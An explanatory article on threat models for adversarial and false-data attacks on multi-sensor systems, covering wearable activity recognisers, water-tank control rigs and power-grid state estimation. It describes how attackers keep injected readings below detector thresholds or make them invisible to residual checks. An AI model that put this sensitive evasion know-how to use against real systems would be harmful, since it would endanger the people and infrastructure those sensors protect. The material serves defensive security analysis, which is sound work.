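# Threat models for partial-knowledge attacks on multi-sensor systems: what an adversary must know, observe and control

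## Sensor systems, their attackers and the terms used to describe them

A multi-sensor system passes readings from several sensors to a model that infers something, such as what a wearer is doing or where a car is. Engineers use several sensors so that they can complement and check one another, but an attacker can interfere with any of them. The attacker doesn't need to control every sensor, and might control one of three wearable devices and have an exact copy of the model, but know nothing about the wearer. Security researchers describe such assumptions in a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker already knows, which readings the attacker can see, and which the attacker can change.

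### From a movement to a decision

The wearable activity recogniser studied in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) is an example of a multi-sensor system. A person wears devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. The wrist and ankle devices each carry a three-axis accelerometer, a three-axis gyroscope (which measures rotation) and a three-axis magnetometer (which measures the surrounding magnetic field). The chest device carries a three-axis accelerometer and two electrocardiogram leads. Each axis or lead produces one stream of numbers, called a channel. The system has 23 channels: nine from the wrist, nine from the ankle and five from the chest. A device is the physical unit that carries the channels, and an attacker who breaks into one usually gets all of its channels.

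The devices take 50 samples a second and send them to a server, where a neural network processes windows of 500 samples, or ten seconds of movement, and assigns each window to one of twelve activities. Each window holds 11,500 numbers, 4,500 of them from the ankle. No single device is enough to recognise every activity reliably. When Kurniawan and colleagues trained similar models on one device each, the chest model recognised only 48% of the standing windows and the wrist model 53% of the walking ones. With all three devices, at least 93% of the windows were recognised for every activity.

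Each of those numbers starts as something physical. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor security, describes the usual parts of a sensor. A transducer turns the stimulus into a weak electrical signal, conditioning circuits amplify, filter and digitize it, and a communication interface passes the result on. These parts can respond to things they were not designed to measure, so a false reading can arise before any software has run. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of cyber-physical systems, points out that attacks that exploit this need no digital break-in and often look like an oddity of the environment. False values can also enter on the communication link, where someone who modifies sensor data in transit can substitute values of their choosing, according to *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025).

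Majidzadeh Gorjani, Jaros and Bilik (2026), in *Sensor-based human activity recognition using wrist and ankle wearables*, built a live system with two devices and timed its steps. The devices send 18 channels over Wi-Fi to a computer, which normalises each channel by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data. Filling a window of 120 samples takes 1.8 seconds. The neural network then needs 1.8 milliseconds, a majority vote over recent predictions removes brief errors, and the system sends a command to the building's lights, blinds and temperature control. Everything after the window fills takes 15 milliseconds. The vote was meant to smooth out noise, but it also constrains an attacker, because a single prediction flipped by a false reading is outvoted.

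At some point along this path the system combines the channels, a step called fusion. In early fusion, the model mixes the channels at the input and can learn relations between them from the first layer. In late fusion, it processes each sensor or channel separately and combines the results near the end. Hybrid designs do some of both. According to *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable health monitoring, one advantage of fusion is that different sensors fail in different ways, so a model can check one against another.

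How well that works depends on the design. Hasegawa (2026), in *Channel-Free Human Activity Recognition via Inductive-Bias-Aware Fusion Design*, trained several models on recordings from nine people and then set a random half of the channels to zero. The accuracy of a conventional model, built for a fixed list of channels, fell from 80.3% to 46.6%, while that of a late-fusion model fell from 83.4% to 76.6%. This does not show that late fusion resists attack, because the channels were chosen at random and the late-fusion model averaged only over those still marked as valid. An attacker would send plausible values and leave the corrupted channels marked as valid. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states the general rule that evidence that a mechanism withstands random corruption is no evidence that it withstands an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the attack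 around it.

A detector may run alongside the model. In the most common textbook form, it predicts each reading from earlier readings or from the other sensors, then subtracts the prediction from the received reading to get the residual. The detector raises an alarm when a score computed from the residuals passes a threshold. A stealthy attack keeps the score below that threshold. Other detectors examine the shape of the signal. *ReLATE+* (2025) describes one that examines the frequencies in a set of time series and classifies the set as unattacked, partly attacked or fully attacked. Detection might work well against an attacker who holds only one device because, as Kurniawan and colleagues suggest, someone who cannot see the other sensors may send signals that disagree with them.

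### Adversarial examples, budgets and success rates

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt this broad definition and observe that much of the literature means something narrower, a correctly handled input plus a small change. If x is the true input and x′ the altered one, researchers choose a distance D and require

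D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, which can be measured using several common distances. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single reading may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε. Under the ℓ0 norm, at most ε readings may change.

The physical change that a budget permits on a sensor channel depends on the budget's units. If ε applies after normalisation, a channel with standard deviation σ may move by εσ in its original units, so the same budget permits a large physical change on one channel and a tiny one on another. A budget also limits how much the attacker changes, but not where. An ℓ0 budget of 4,500 readings would let an attacker spread the changes over all three wearables, whereas an attacker who has broken into the ankle device can change only the 4,500 readings from that device. A threat model therefore has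 to specify the compromised set, which is the set of channels the attacker controls, separately from the budget.

Part of the machine-learning literature uses "threat model" more narrowly, to mean only the distance and its threshold. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines it as exactly that pair. A claim of robustness "under the ℓ∞ threat model" may therefore not specify what the attacker knows or sees. The claim also does not carry over to other budgets. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports an experiment that trained each model against attacks of one size and tested it against attacks of every size. At each test size, the best model was nearly always the one trained at that size.

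There is also less reason to keep changes small in sensor data than in photographs. A person might notice a large alteration to a picture, but hardly anybody watches raw accelerometer traces. A false reading has to get past the detector instead, if there is one, and a detector may accept a large change that is consistent with the other sensors but flag a small one that is not.

A targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen wrong output, such as "walking" when the wearer is lying down, while an untargeted attack is meant to produce any wrong output. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Kurniawan and colleagues, whose attacks are targeted, calculate it by dividing the number of time slots in which the model gives the attacker's chosen activity by the number of slots attacked. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable, because an attack that only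 reduced the twelve-activity model to guessing evenly would score 92% as an untargeted attack and 8% as a targeted one.

Defenders often report the complement, robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which covers a sensor classifier used with particle accelerators, defines it as the fraction of test inputs for which the attack finds no permitted change that alters the prediction. The figure is optimistic because an attack can miss a change that exists. The opposite error can occur when an attack program works on a simplified version of the problem, since it may report a success that the real system would not allow. The study therefore also rebuilds each altered signal and counts it as a success only if the true threat model permits it.

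The attacks discussed here target a model that has finished training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Poisoning is a current concern for wearables. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts training data until the recogniser consistently classifies sitting as standing. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites findings that practitioners fear poisoning and model theft most, while most research is on evasion. Partial knowledge of sensors, however, matters mainly when the model is in use, because the attacker must then act on live readings without seeing all of them.

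### What "white-box" leaves out

Researchers usually sort attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker knows only what queries or outputs reveal, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) noted that papers were already using the same term for different attackers, and the definitions still differ. For example, an attacker might have the model's architecture and every parameter but not its training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, which includes this attacker. NIST classifies the same attacker as grey-box.

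A bigger difficulty for sensor systems is that the labels describe only what the attacker knows about the model. Three attackers could each have a perfect copy of the network on the server but different access to the sensors. The first has broken into all three wearables. The second, like the attacker in Kurniawan and colleagues' experiment, can read and alter the ankle device but cannot see the other 14 channels. The third can alter the ankle channels without reading them, and knows only how other people walk. All three are white-box attackers, but one would not expect them to do equally well.

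It matters whose body the sensors measure, because the model learned from particular people. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024), in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, point out that readings differ greatly with a device's position on the body, and that models trained on them therefore learn different mappings. The effect is visible even without an attacker. The neural network that Majidzadeh Gorjani and colleagues trained scored 99.0% on held-out data from the same dataset but 93.5% on a dataset recorded separately; for vacuum cleaning, it dropped from 98.6% to 85.5%. If the defender's own model performs worse on new recordings, an attack prepared on recordings from another source may well do so too. A threat model therefore needs separate entries for model knowledge, knowledge of the person (subject knowledge), the channels the attacker can see and the channels the attacker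 can alter.

### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a threat model, which specifies the conditions under which the defence should hold. Without one, the claim that a system is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the defended model. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a larger change that defeats it may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

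Whether a defence is judged effective can depend on the threat model chosen. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines defences that alter a language model's outputs so that others cannot train a good copy on them. One such defence was largely effective under one threat model but failed under another, against an attacker who added a single token.

A tester can assume a worst-case attacker, who knows the model and the defence completely and, in a sensor system, might also see and alter every channel. Such a test is meant to find rare failures as well as to stop criminals. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas an adversary searches for it directly. A system that survives a thorough search of this kind should also survive weaker attackers with the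 same goal and budget, but surviving weaker attackers does not show that it would survive a worst-case one.

A realistic attacker has only the powers that a real person could plausibly have. Xiao and colleagues find that most sensor studies assume an attacker with partial knowledge, gained by examining an identical device or reading its documentation. The attacker in these studies has no physical access to the victim's sensor and gets only indirect feedback, such as a change in the system's behaviour. Tests against such attackers can help a defender decide what to spend money on. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intruders, argues that real intruders cannot obtain a deployed model's gradients (the quantities that show how each input affects the output). It cites earlier work that found no concrete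 evidence that an intruder had ever used them. Gilmer and colleagues would also ask whether the attacker has an easier route that involves no adversarial example, which for a wearable might be taking the device off.

*Obfuscated Gradients* holds that any compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the right to query the model. *A No-Defense Defense* objects that intrusion detectors do not take queries from outsiders. Both can be right, because the first is asking whether a defence is sound and the second whether a particular threat is likely. It is a mistake to use a result for one question to answer the other, for example by treating a successful attack with all 23 channels as evidence that stolen ankle bands are dangerous, or a failed attack by a poorly informed intruder as proof that a system is safe.

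An attack can be realistic even if it assumes full knowledge of the model. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users. But the recogniser on the server may be an open model that anyone can download, or one that an attacker can reconstruct from its outputs, as Kurniawan and colleagues note. In that case, the doubtful assumption is that the attacker can observe every sensor.

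A defender who counts on the attacker not seeing the other sensors is treating their readings as a secret. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, that the workings of a defence should never be secret, but they allow a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. The wearer's live chest readings meet the first condition fairly well, since new ones arrive fifty times a second. They meet the second less well, because chest, wrist and ankle move together, and an attacker who buys the same devices and wears them can learn to estimate the hidden channels from the visible ones.

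## Writing down what an attacker knows, observes and controls

Control engineers face the same problem in factories and water systems, where an attacker might read some signals, alter others and know the physics only roughly. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe such an attacker by its prior knowledge of the system, the signals it can read and the signals it can alter. They treat these as the axes of an "attack space", in which each kind of attack is a point.

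### The attack space

The system in their analysis has a physical process, a controller that reads sensors and sends commands to actuators such as pumps, and a detector that works from the same data as the controller. At time step k the sensors produce a list of readings y_k, but the controller receives ỹ_k, which may differ if an attacker has interfered. The attacker's prior knowledge, K, consists of models of the process, the controller and the detector, any of which may be missing or only approximately right. I_k is the data that the attacker has gathered up to step k. The attack is then

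a_k = g(K, I_k),

where a_k is the change the attacker makes at step k and g is whatever rule the attacker uses to choose it. The attacker can't use readings that don't exist yet, since I_k stops at step k.

The change also reaches the system only through the channels under the attacker's control. For sensor readings, Teixeira and colleagues write this as

ỹ_k = y_k + Γb_k,

where b_k holds one number for each controlled channel and Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that routes each number to its channel. In the wearable recogniser, y_k has 23 readings. For an attacker who holds the ankle device, b_k has nine numbers and Γ has 23 rows and nine columns, and the other 14 readings arrive unchanged whatever the attacker puts in b_k. A similar matrix picks out the channels that the attacker can read, which need not be the same ones. An attacker may also interfere with the process directly, for example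 by draining a tank, and the equations have a separate term for that.

### Six attacks and what each one needs

| Attack | Prior knowledge | Observation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Chosen channels | None |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks chosen channels |
| Replay | None for the replay itself | Records the channels to be replayed | Alters only channels already recorded |
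| Bias injection | How the system and detector settle under a constant offset | None | Alters chosen sensor and actuator channels |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact dynamics of the process | None | Alters all actuator channels |
| Covert | Exact process, controller and detector | All channels | Alters all channels |

Eavesdropping changes nothing by itself, but it can supply the data for another attack. Denial of service requires no understanding of the data, and its effect depends on how the receiver handles missing readings. *Attack Models and Scenarios for Networked Control Systems* (Teixeira, Pérez and colleagues, 2012), an earlier conference paper on the attack space, replaces them with zeros, whereas the fuller version repeats the last reading received. The choice would matter for a wearable because an accelerometer at rest registers gravity. Raw zeros on all three axes would look like free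 fall, while a repeated reading would look like somebody keeping still.

In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings and later sends them in place of the live ones. An attacker who replays every sensor can, under known conditions, hide a physical attack without any model of the process. If the attacker replays only some sensors, readings from the others may contradict the recording. The attacker then has to know the process well enough to choose a physical action that the other sensors won't register, so an attacker who controls fewer sensors needs to know more.

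Bias injection adds a constant offset a to the chosen channels. Once the system has settled, the offset shifts the state of the process by G_x a and the residual by G_r a, where G_x and G_r are fixed matrices. The most damaging offset maximizes ‖G_x a‖ while keeping ‖G_r a‖ ≤ δ, where δ is the margin below the alarm threshold. If some offset shifts the state without shifting the residual, the damage has no limit in this model. The attacker needs to know G_x and G_r but not the full dynamics, and can calculate the offset in advance without seeing any live readings.

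A zero-dynamics attack uses false commands whose effects on the sensors cancel out. Suppose the attack's contribution to the state follows x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Ba_k and its contribution to the readings is Cx_k. For some systems there is a number ν, a direction d and a state x_0 such that

Ax_0 + Bd = νx_0 and Cx_0 = 0.

If the attacker sends a_k = ν^k d and the attack's contribution to the state starts at x_0, that contribution equals ν^k x_0 at every later step, and the readings change by ν^k Cx_0 = 0. When |ν| > 1, the contribution grows at every step while staying hidden. In practice it starts from zero rather than from x_0, so the attack leaves some trace in the readings. Teixeira and colleagues also describe a local version for an attacker who knows only one part of the process and how that part acts on the rest. The disturbance must then cancel at the neighbouring parts as well as at the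 sensors.

The covert attacker knows, observes and controls everything, and can therefore issue false commands, calculate their effects and subtract those effects from the readings. Teixeira and colleagues noted that most research at the time assumed attackers of roughly this strength and left much of the attack space unexplored. In the journal version's abstract, they limit their analysis to linear time-invariant systems, whose equations are linear and do not change over time. A neural network classifying human movement is not such a system, so the wearable recogniser can be described with the same axes but not the same formulas.

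### Attacks on four water tanks

Teixeira and colleagues staged four of the attacks (all but eavesdropping and the covert attack) on a laboratory rig with four water tanks, two pumps, two sensors and a wireless network. The detector raised an alarm when the residual reached 0.40. Of that threshold, 0.15 allowed for normal operation and 0.25 was a margin the experimenters chose for illustration.

The denial-of-service attack did the least harm. It blocked 90% of the packets from both sensors, which raised the residual, but not to the threshold, and hardly changed the water levels. The rig was holding its levels constant at the time, so an old reading was nearly as good as a new one. The same attack might have done more harm while the levels were meant to change.

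In the replay attack, the attacker emptied a tank while controlling one sensor. The attacker began replaying old readings at about 90 seconds, opened the tap of tank 4 ten seconds later and closed it after another 80 seconds. The replay continued until the levels had recovered, and no alarm sounded. This attacker needed no equations but had to know the rig's layout, because the plan worked only if draining tank 4 did not affect the other sensor's readings.

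In the bias injection attack, the attacker altered one pump's commands and one sensor's readings. Tank 4 overflowed about 155 seconds after the attack began, again without an alarm. The zero-dynamics attacker controlled both pumps, knew the process dynamics, and emptied tank 3 in about 25 seconds. A pump then reached its limit, the linear equations no longer described the rig, and the alarm went off, too late to prevent the damage. The two times are not directly comparable because the rig was set up differently for each attack.

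These are single illustrative runs, with an alarm threshold the experimenters chose, so a defender can't use them to estimate how often such attacks would succeed. They do show that an attacker with one sensor and a little knowledge of the layout can do serious damage, while another who blocks most of the data from every sensor may achieve almost nothing.

### The FAIL model

The attack space has no place for training data, since its controller follows equations that an engineer wrote down. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a scheme for learned models. Its name stands for four dimensions:

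- **Features:** the inputs to the model that the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning method, including the architecture and parameters.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples available to the attacker.
- **Leverage:** the features that the attacker can alter.

They were partly responding to confusion over the term "black-box". One published black-box attacker knew every feature the model used, while another had only the raw data from which the model's owner computed the features.

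Suciu and colleagues then measured how much an attacker loses by being weaker on each dimension. They trained a neural network that read handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy and ran a well-known targeted evasion attack against it, with 100 attempts per experiment. An attacker without the target network had to train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and design the attack on that. The researchers therefore recorded the success rate on both the attacker's model and the target.

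| Attacker | Success on attacker's model | Success on target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full knowledge and control | 80% | 80% |
| **Features:** knows only the central 62% of the image | 86% | 7% |
| **Features:** knows only the central 33% | 67% | 3% |
| **Algorithm:** surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| **Algorithm:** surrogate has half the neurons in its fully connected layers | 82% | 20% |
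| **Instances:** has 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |
| **Leverage:** can alter the central 62% | 80% | 80% |
| **Leverage:** can alter the central 41% | 80% | 34% |
| **Leverage:** can alter the central 18% | 80% | 4% |

(Suciu and colleagues describe the feature percentages as the share of pixels removed, but cropping three or six pixels from each side of a 28-by-28 image leaves 62% or 33%, so they must be the share that remained.)

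The attackers with incomplete knowledge would have badly misjudged their chances. The attacker with the shallower surrogate succeeded 99 times out of 100 on that surrogate but only 10 times on the target. A tester who reports success on the surrogate alone could make the same mistake. With 100 attempts per row, small differences such as 3% against 7% may be due to chance.

The experiments isolate the dimensions less neatly than the row labels suggest. An attacker with 70% of the training data has to train a new network, and so lacks both the target's parameters and the other 30% of the data. No row covers an attacker who has all the data but not the parameters, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 80% to 18% is due to each gap.

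The leverage results also need care because the researchers designed each attack as if every pixel were available and then discarded the changes near the edge. Success on the attacker's own model therefore stayed at 80% even when the attacker could alter only 18% of the image. An attacker who knew about the restriction would have put all the changes in the permitted area and might have done better than 4%. When testing a sensor system, a tester should restrict the attack program to the channels the attacker controls before the search starts, rather than delete the forbidden changes afterwards.

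Which dimension matters most seems to depend on the system. Suciu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a poisoning attack that planted examples in the training data. Against a detector of malicious Android apps, the attack succeeded 50% of the time with full knowledge, but only 12% when the attacker knew 60% of the features and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. An attacker who did not know the algorithm still succeeded 33% to 35% of the time, and one who could alter only about 40% of the features succeeded 32% of the time. Against an image classifier, the same attack succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and between 62% and 78% in every weakened version. Keeping the features secret would therefore have helped protect the malware detector a great deal but made almost no difference to the image classifier.

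### How NIST now sorts attackers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, separates knowledge from capability. It classifies knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, and refers readers to the FAIL model for the range of grey-box attackers. A white-box attacker may also know about the defences in place, so the category can include an adaptive attacker. As of December 2026, the March 2025 edition appears to be the latest, although NIST had planned to update it annually.

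The taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive models, which include the wearable recogniser. Four concern how the model is built: control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of the source code, and a limit on the attacker's choice of training labels. The other two matter for evasion. "Testing data control" means the attacker can alter the inputs to the finished model, and "query access" means the attacker can submit inputs and receive predictions. Vassilev and colleagues also divide black-box evasion attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in its answers, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final answer.

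The category "testing data control" is too coarse for a multi-sensor system, because it covers both an attacker who controls one accelerometer axis and one who controls all 23 channels. Vassilev and colleagues apply one taxonomy to every kind of data and list the resilience of models that combine several kinds as an open problem. Some studies have found that combining kinds of data makes a model harder to attack, while others have successfully attacked such models through all their inputs at once.

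### Where the schemes overlap

| Assumption | Attack space | FAIL | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | K | Algorithm | White-, grey- or black-box |
| Training data | No entry | Instances | Part of knowledge |
| Live readings | I_k, by channel and time | Features, without time | No entry |
| Outputs of the model | Controller's commands, within I_k | Query limit, as a budget constraint | Query access |
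| Channels altered | Γ, by channel | Leverage | Testing data control |
| The person being measured | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry |

"Features" in FAIL covers both knowing that an input exists and seeing its current value. This matters in the digit experiments, two of which let the attacker effectively change the same central 62% of the image. The attacker who had the target model and saw the whole image succeeded 80% of the time, while the attacker who knew only the central part succeeded 7% of the time. The difference comes from knowledge rather than control. But the weaker attacker lacked both the target model and the outer pixels of the image under attack, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two. An attacker can have one without the other, like the ankle attacker described earlier.

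FAIL also does not model time. Its evasion attacker reads a finished image and then edits it, whereas someone altering a live stream from an ankle sensor must send the first reading of a ten-second window before the last one exists. The attacker could avoid this only by delaying the whole window, which a server might notice. The attack space handles timing well, because I_k grows at each time step for an attacker who is listening and stops growing for one who has only a recording.

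Neither scheme separates knowledge of the wearer from other knowledge. In the attack space, K describes the one process under attack. An attacker who has studied other people and an attacker who knows this wearer well but misunderstands the sensors could both be represented as having an inaccurate model of that process. In FAIL, the closest dimension is instances, meaning the training examples. A wearable's buyer is usually not in the training data, so an attacker could have the complete training set but no recordings of the victim, or recordings of the victim but none of the training set.

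### A form for stating a threat model

The form below combines the schemes and adds an entry for the person. Its entries describe a hypothetical attacker who has broken into the ankle device and obtained a copy of the model.

| Entry | What to state | The ankle attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The output sought, for how long, and what counts as success | "Walking" for one hour while the wearer lies down; success is the share of windows classified as walking |
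| Model knowledge | Architecture, parameters, training data, preprocessing | Exact network and normalisation constants; no training data |
| Detector knowledge | Method, threshold, response to an alarm | Not applicable: no detector in use |
| Subject knowledge | Recordings or facts about this wearer | None; has recordings of ten other people |
| Observation | Channels seen, live or recorded, and any delay | Nine ankle channels, live; none of the other 14 |
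| Outputs and queries | Labels or scores, number and rate | Unlimited queries to the copy; no view of the server's answers |
| Control | Channels altered or blocked, and any physical action | Alters or blocks the nine ankle channels; no physical action |
| Perturbation budget | Distance, limit and units | Any value within the sensor's range, in original units |
| Timing | How soon the attacker must send each altered reading | Within 20 milliseconds, before the next reading |

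Every entry should be filled in, because a blank could mean "none", "not applicable" or "unknown", and the difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat a test. Suciu and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, distinguished assumptions that were irrelevant to an attack from those that the researchers had omitted. They found, for instance, that one well-known evasion study specified what the attacker knew about the model and did not need training data, but never discussed knowledge of the features.

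The form is most useful when the same term describes two different attackers. Suppose a stranger and a housemate both want the recogniser to output "walking". Both can alter the nine ankle channels, with the same budget and timing, and neither knows anything about how the model works. Most researchers would call both black-box attackers.

| Entry | Stranger | Housemate |
|---|---|---|
| Model knowledge | None | None |
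| Subject knowledge | None | A week of recordings of the wearer from all three devices |
| Observation | Nine ankle channels, live | No live readings |
| Outputs and queries | Scores for all twelve activities, through the stranger's own account | The chosen activity only, guessed from how the lights respond |

The stranger can experiment freely on the model but has to guess how this wearer moves. The housemate has the opposite problem and would also learn slowly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The stranger might run that many quickly through an account, but 1,000 separate ten-second windows on the wearer's own devices would take the housemate 2.8 hours.

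If two attackers have the same goal and every entry on the form gives the first at least as much as the second, the first is at least as strong, because it can ignore the surplus and do whatever the second does. This rule doesn't rank the stranger and the housemate in either direction, so a defence that stops one may still fail against the other. The rule applies to the best attack available to each attacker, and measured success rates don't always follow it. In the poisoning experiments on images, an attacker who could alter 75% of the pixels succeeded 78% of the time, against 70% for one who could alter them all. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the restriction made the planted images less conspicuous. The unrestricted attacker could have made the same images, so the 70% understates what it could do.

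## Choosing how many sensors the attacker controls

The more sensors an attacker controls, the easier it is to make false readings agree with one another. If a system follows known linear equations, its defender can calculate how many compromised sensors can be corrected for, how many can only be detected, and how many could go unnoticed. These numbers depend on which sensors the attacker controls, and sometimes on how the attacker gained control of them. For models that learn from data, defenders usually have no such calculation.

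### Routes to control

An attacker can interfere at several points between a physical event and a decision. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) covers attacks on what the sensors measure, on the sensors themselves, and on the links that carry their reports to a central computer, called the fusion centre. The attacker might also take over the fusion centre, which in the wearable system is the server.

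| Route | What the attacker does | Example with the ankle device | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conditions | Changes what the sensor measures | Shakes the device | Perhaps only what is visible from outside |
| Sensor | Changes readings inside the device | Alters its software | That device's true readings |
| Link | Changes reports in transit | Alters data on the way to the server | The reports, or not even those |
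| Fusion centre | Changes the combined data, the model or the decision | Alters the server's software | Every channel and output |

According to Kallas, an attacker inside one sensor usually can't see what the others measure, and an attacker on a link may not know what the sensor reported.

Authenticating the link may stop an attacker from altering reports in transit, but it doesn't stop them from creating real conditions for sensors to report. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile phone networks, gives the example of a device that deliberately causes a signal condition and reports it truthfully, so the report passes every cryptographic check. The harm in that setting is limited because the readings are true and the network can respond to them. When Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who added genuine traffic to one cell, the network stayed within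 its safe limits with two extra sessions per period. With five, it exceeded them because it ran out of capacity, even though it had correct information throughout.

A wearable is more exposed because shaking an ankle device can create a false record of the wearer's movement even when its sensors accurately measure the device's own. The compromised set should therefore include the device's motion channels.

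An attacker who controls the fusion centre doesn't need to falsify any sensors, and Al-Eryani's proofs exclude such an attacker. Anyone who claims that a system withstands two false sensors should therefore state that they assume an honest fusion centre.

### Why some false readings are invisible

Power companies estimate the voltages across a grid from many meters and check whether the readings fit together. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid's equations can defeat this check. They used a linear approximation of the grid,

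y = Hx + e,

where x lists the n unknown quantities (the state), y lists the m readings, e is noise, and H is a matrix with m rows and n columns. The control centre calculates the estimate

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWy,

where W gives more weight to the more precise meters. It raises an alarm if the residual, y − Hx̂, has a length greater than some threshold.

Suppose the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers that are not all zero. Multiplying Hc by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW gives c, so the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is

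(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂,

which is the same as before. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help, since the attack has no effect on the residual, and the error c can be as large as the attacker likes. The false readings are exactly what the meters would have produced, noise included, if the true state had been x + c.

The attacker must know H, since an injection built from the wrong H generally leaves a trace. The attacker must also control every sensor with a nonzero entry in Hc, so the attack needs as many sensors as Hc has nonzero entries.

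### Four sensors and two unknowns

Consider four sensors that measure two unknown quantities:

y_1 = x_1, y_2 = x_2, y_3 = x_1 − x_2, y_4 = x_1 + x_2.

An invisible injection must have the form

Hc = (c_1, c_2, c_1 − c_2, c_1 + c_2).

The attacker can leave a sensor alone only if its entry is zero. That requires c_1 = 0 for the first sensor, c_2 = 0 for the second, c_1 = c_2 for the third and c_1 = −c_2 for the fourth. Any two of these conditions force c_1 and c_2 to be zero, which means no attack. Every invisible injection therefore alters at least three sensors.

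The table shows what happens without noise when the true state is (2, 1).

| False sensors | Readings received | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 1, 3 | The state is (2, 1) |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 8 | The state is (2, 1) and sensor 4 is false |
| 1 and 3 | 3, 1, 2, 3 | The state is (3, 1) and sensor 4 is false |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | The state is (3, 1) and all sensors are honest |

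If the attacker falsifies one sensor's reading, the other three still match the true state. No other state can match three of the readings, because at least two of those would be unaltered, and any two unaltered readings determine x_1 and x_2. The defender can therefore identify the false sensor and ignore it.

With two false sensors, the defender can tell that something is wrong but may draw the wrong conclusion. In the third row, a defender who looks for the explanation with the fewest false sensors would blame sensor 4, which is honest. A defender who allows for two false sensors can't tell from the readings alone which of four states is right: (3, 1), (2, 1), (3, 0) or (2.5, 0.5).

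An attacker who controls three sensors can avoid detection but may not be able to cause the error they want. An attacker who controls sensors 1, 3 and 4 can't change sensor 2's reading, so c_2 = 0. This attacker can shift the estimate of x_1 by any amount but can't shift the estimate of x_2 without risking an alarm.

A defender can use the same reasoning to decide which sensors to protect. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) covers how to choose meters to secure so that no undetectable injection can change selected state variables. Here, securing sensor 1 forces c_1 = 0 and protects x_1, while securing any two sensors protects both quantities.

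The number of sensors an attacker must control also depends on what each sensor measures. Suppose an engineer replaces sensor 3 with a second sensor that measures x_1. There are still four sensors, but the injection c = (0, 1) now changes the readings of only sensors 2 and 4, so an attacker must control two sensors rather than three.

### The security index

*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (2012) defines the security index of a sensor as the smallest number of sensors an attacker must compromise to falsify that one without detection. For sensor i,

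α_i = the smallest number of non-zero entries in Hc, over all c for which entry i is not zero.

All four sensors in the original example have an index of 3. In the rearranged version, sensors 2 and 4 have an index of 2, while the two that measure x_1 still have an index of 3. A sensor with an index of 1 is the most worrying, because an attacker can falsify its reading without changing any others and the readings will still be consistent.

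Chong and Kuijper (2016), in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, define a single index, δ, for a whole system. It is the smallest number of sensors on which two different states produce different readings, and it works like the minimum distance of an error-correcting code. They prove that, assuming no noise, a defender can detect any attack on fewer than δ sensors and correct any attack on fewer than δ/2. With δ = 3, the defender can detect two false sensors and correct one, as in the example.

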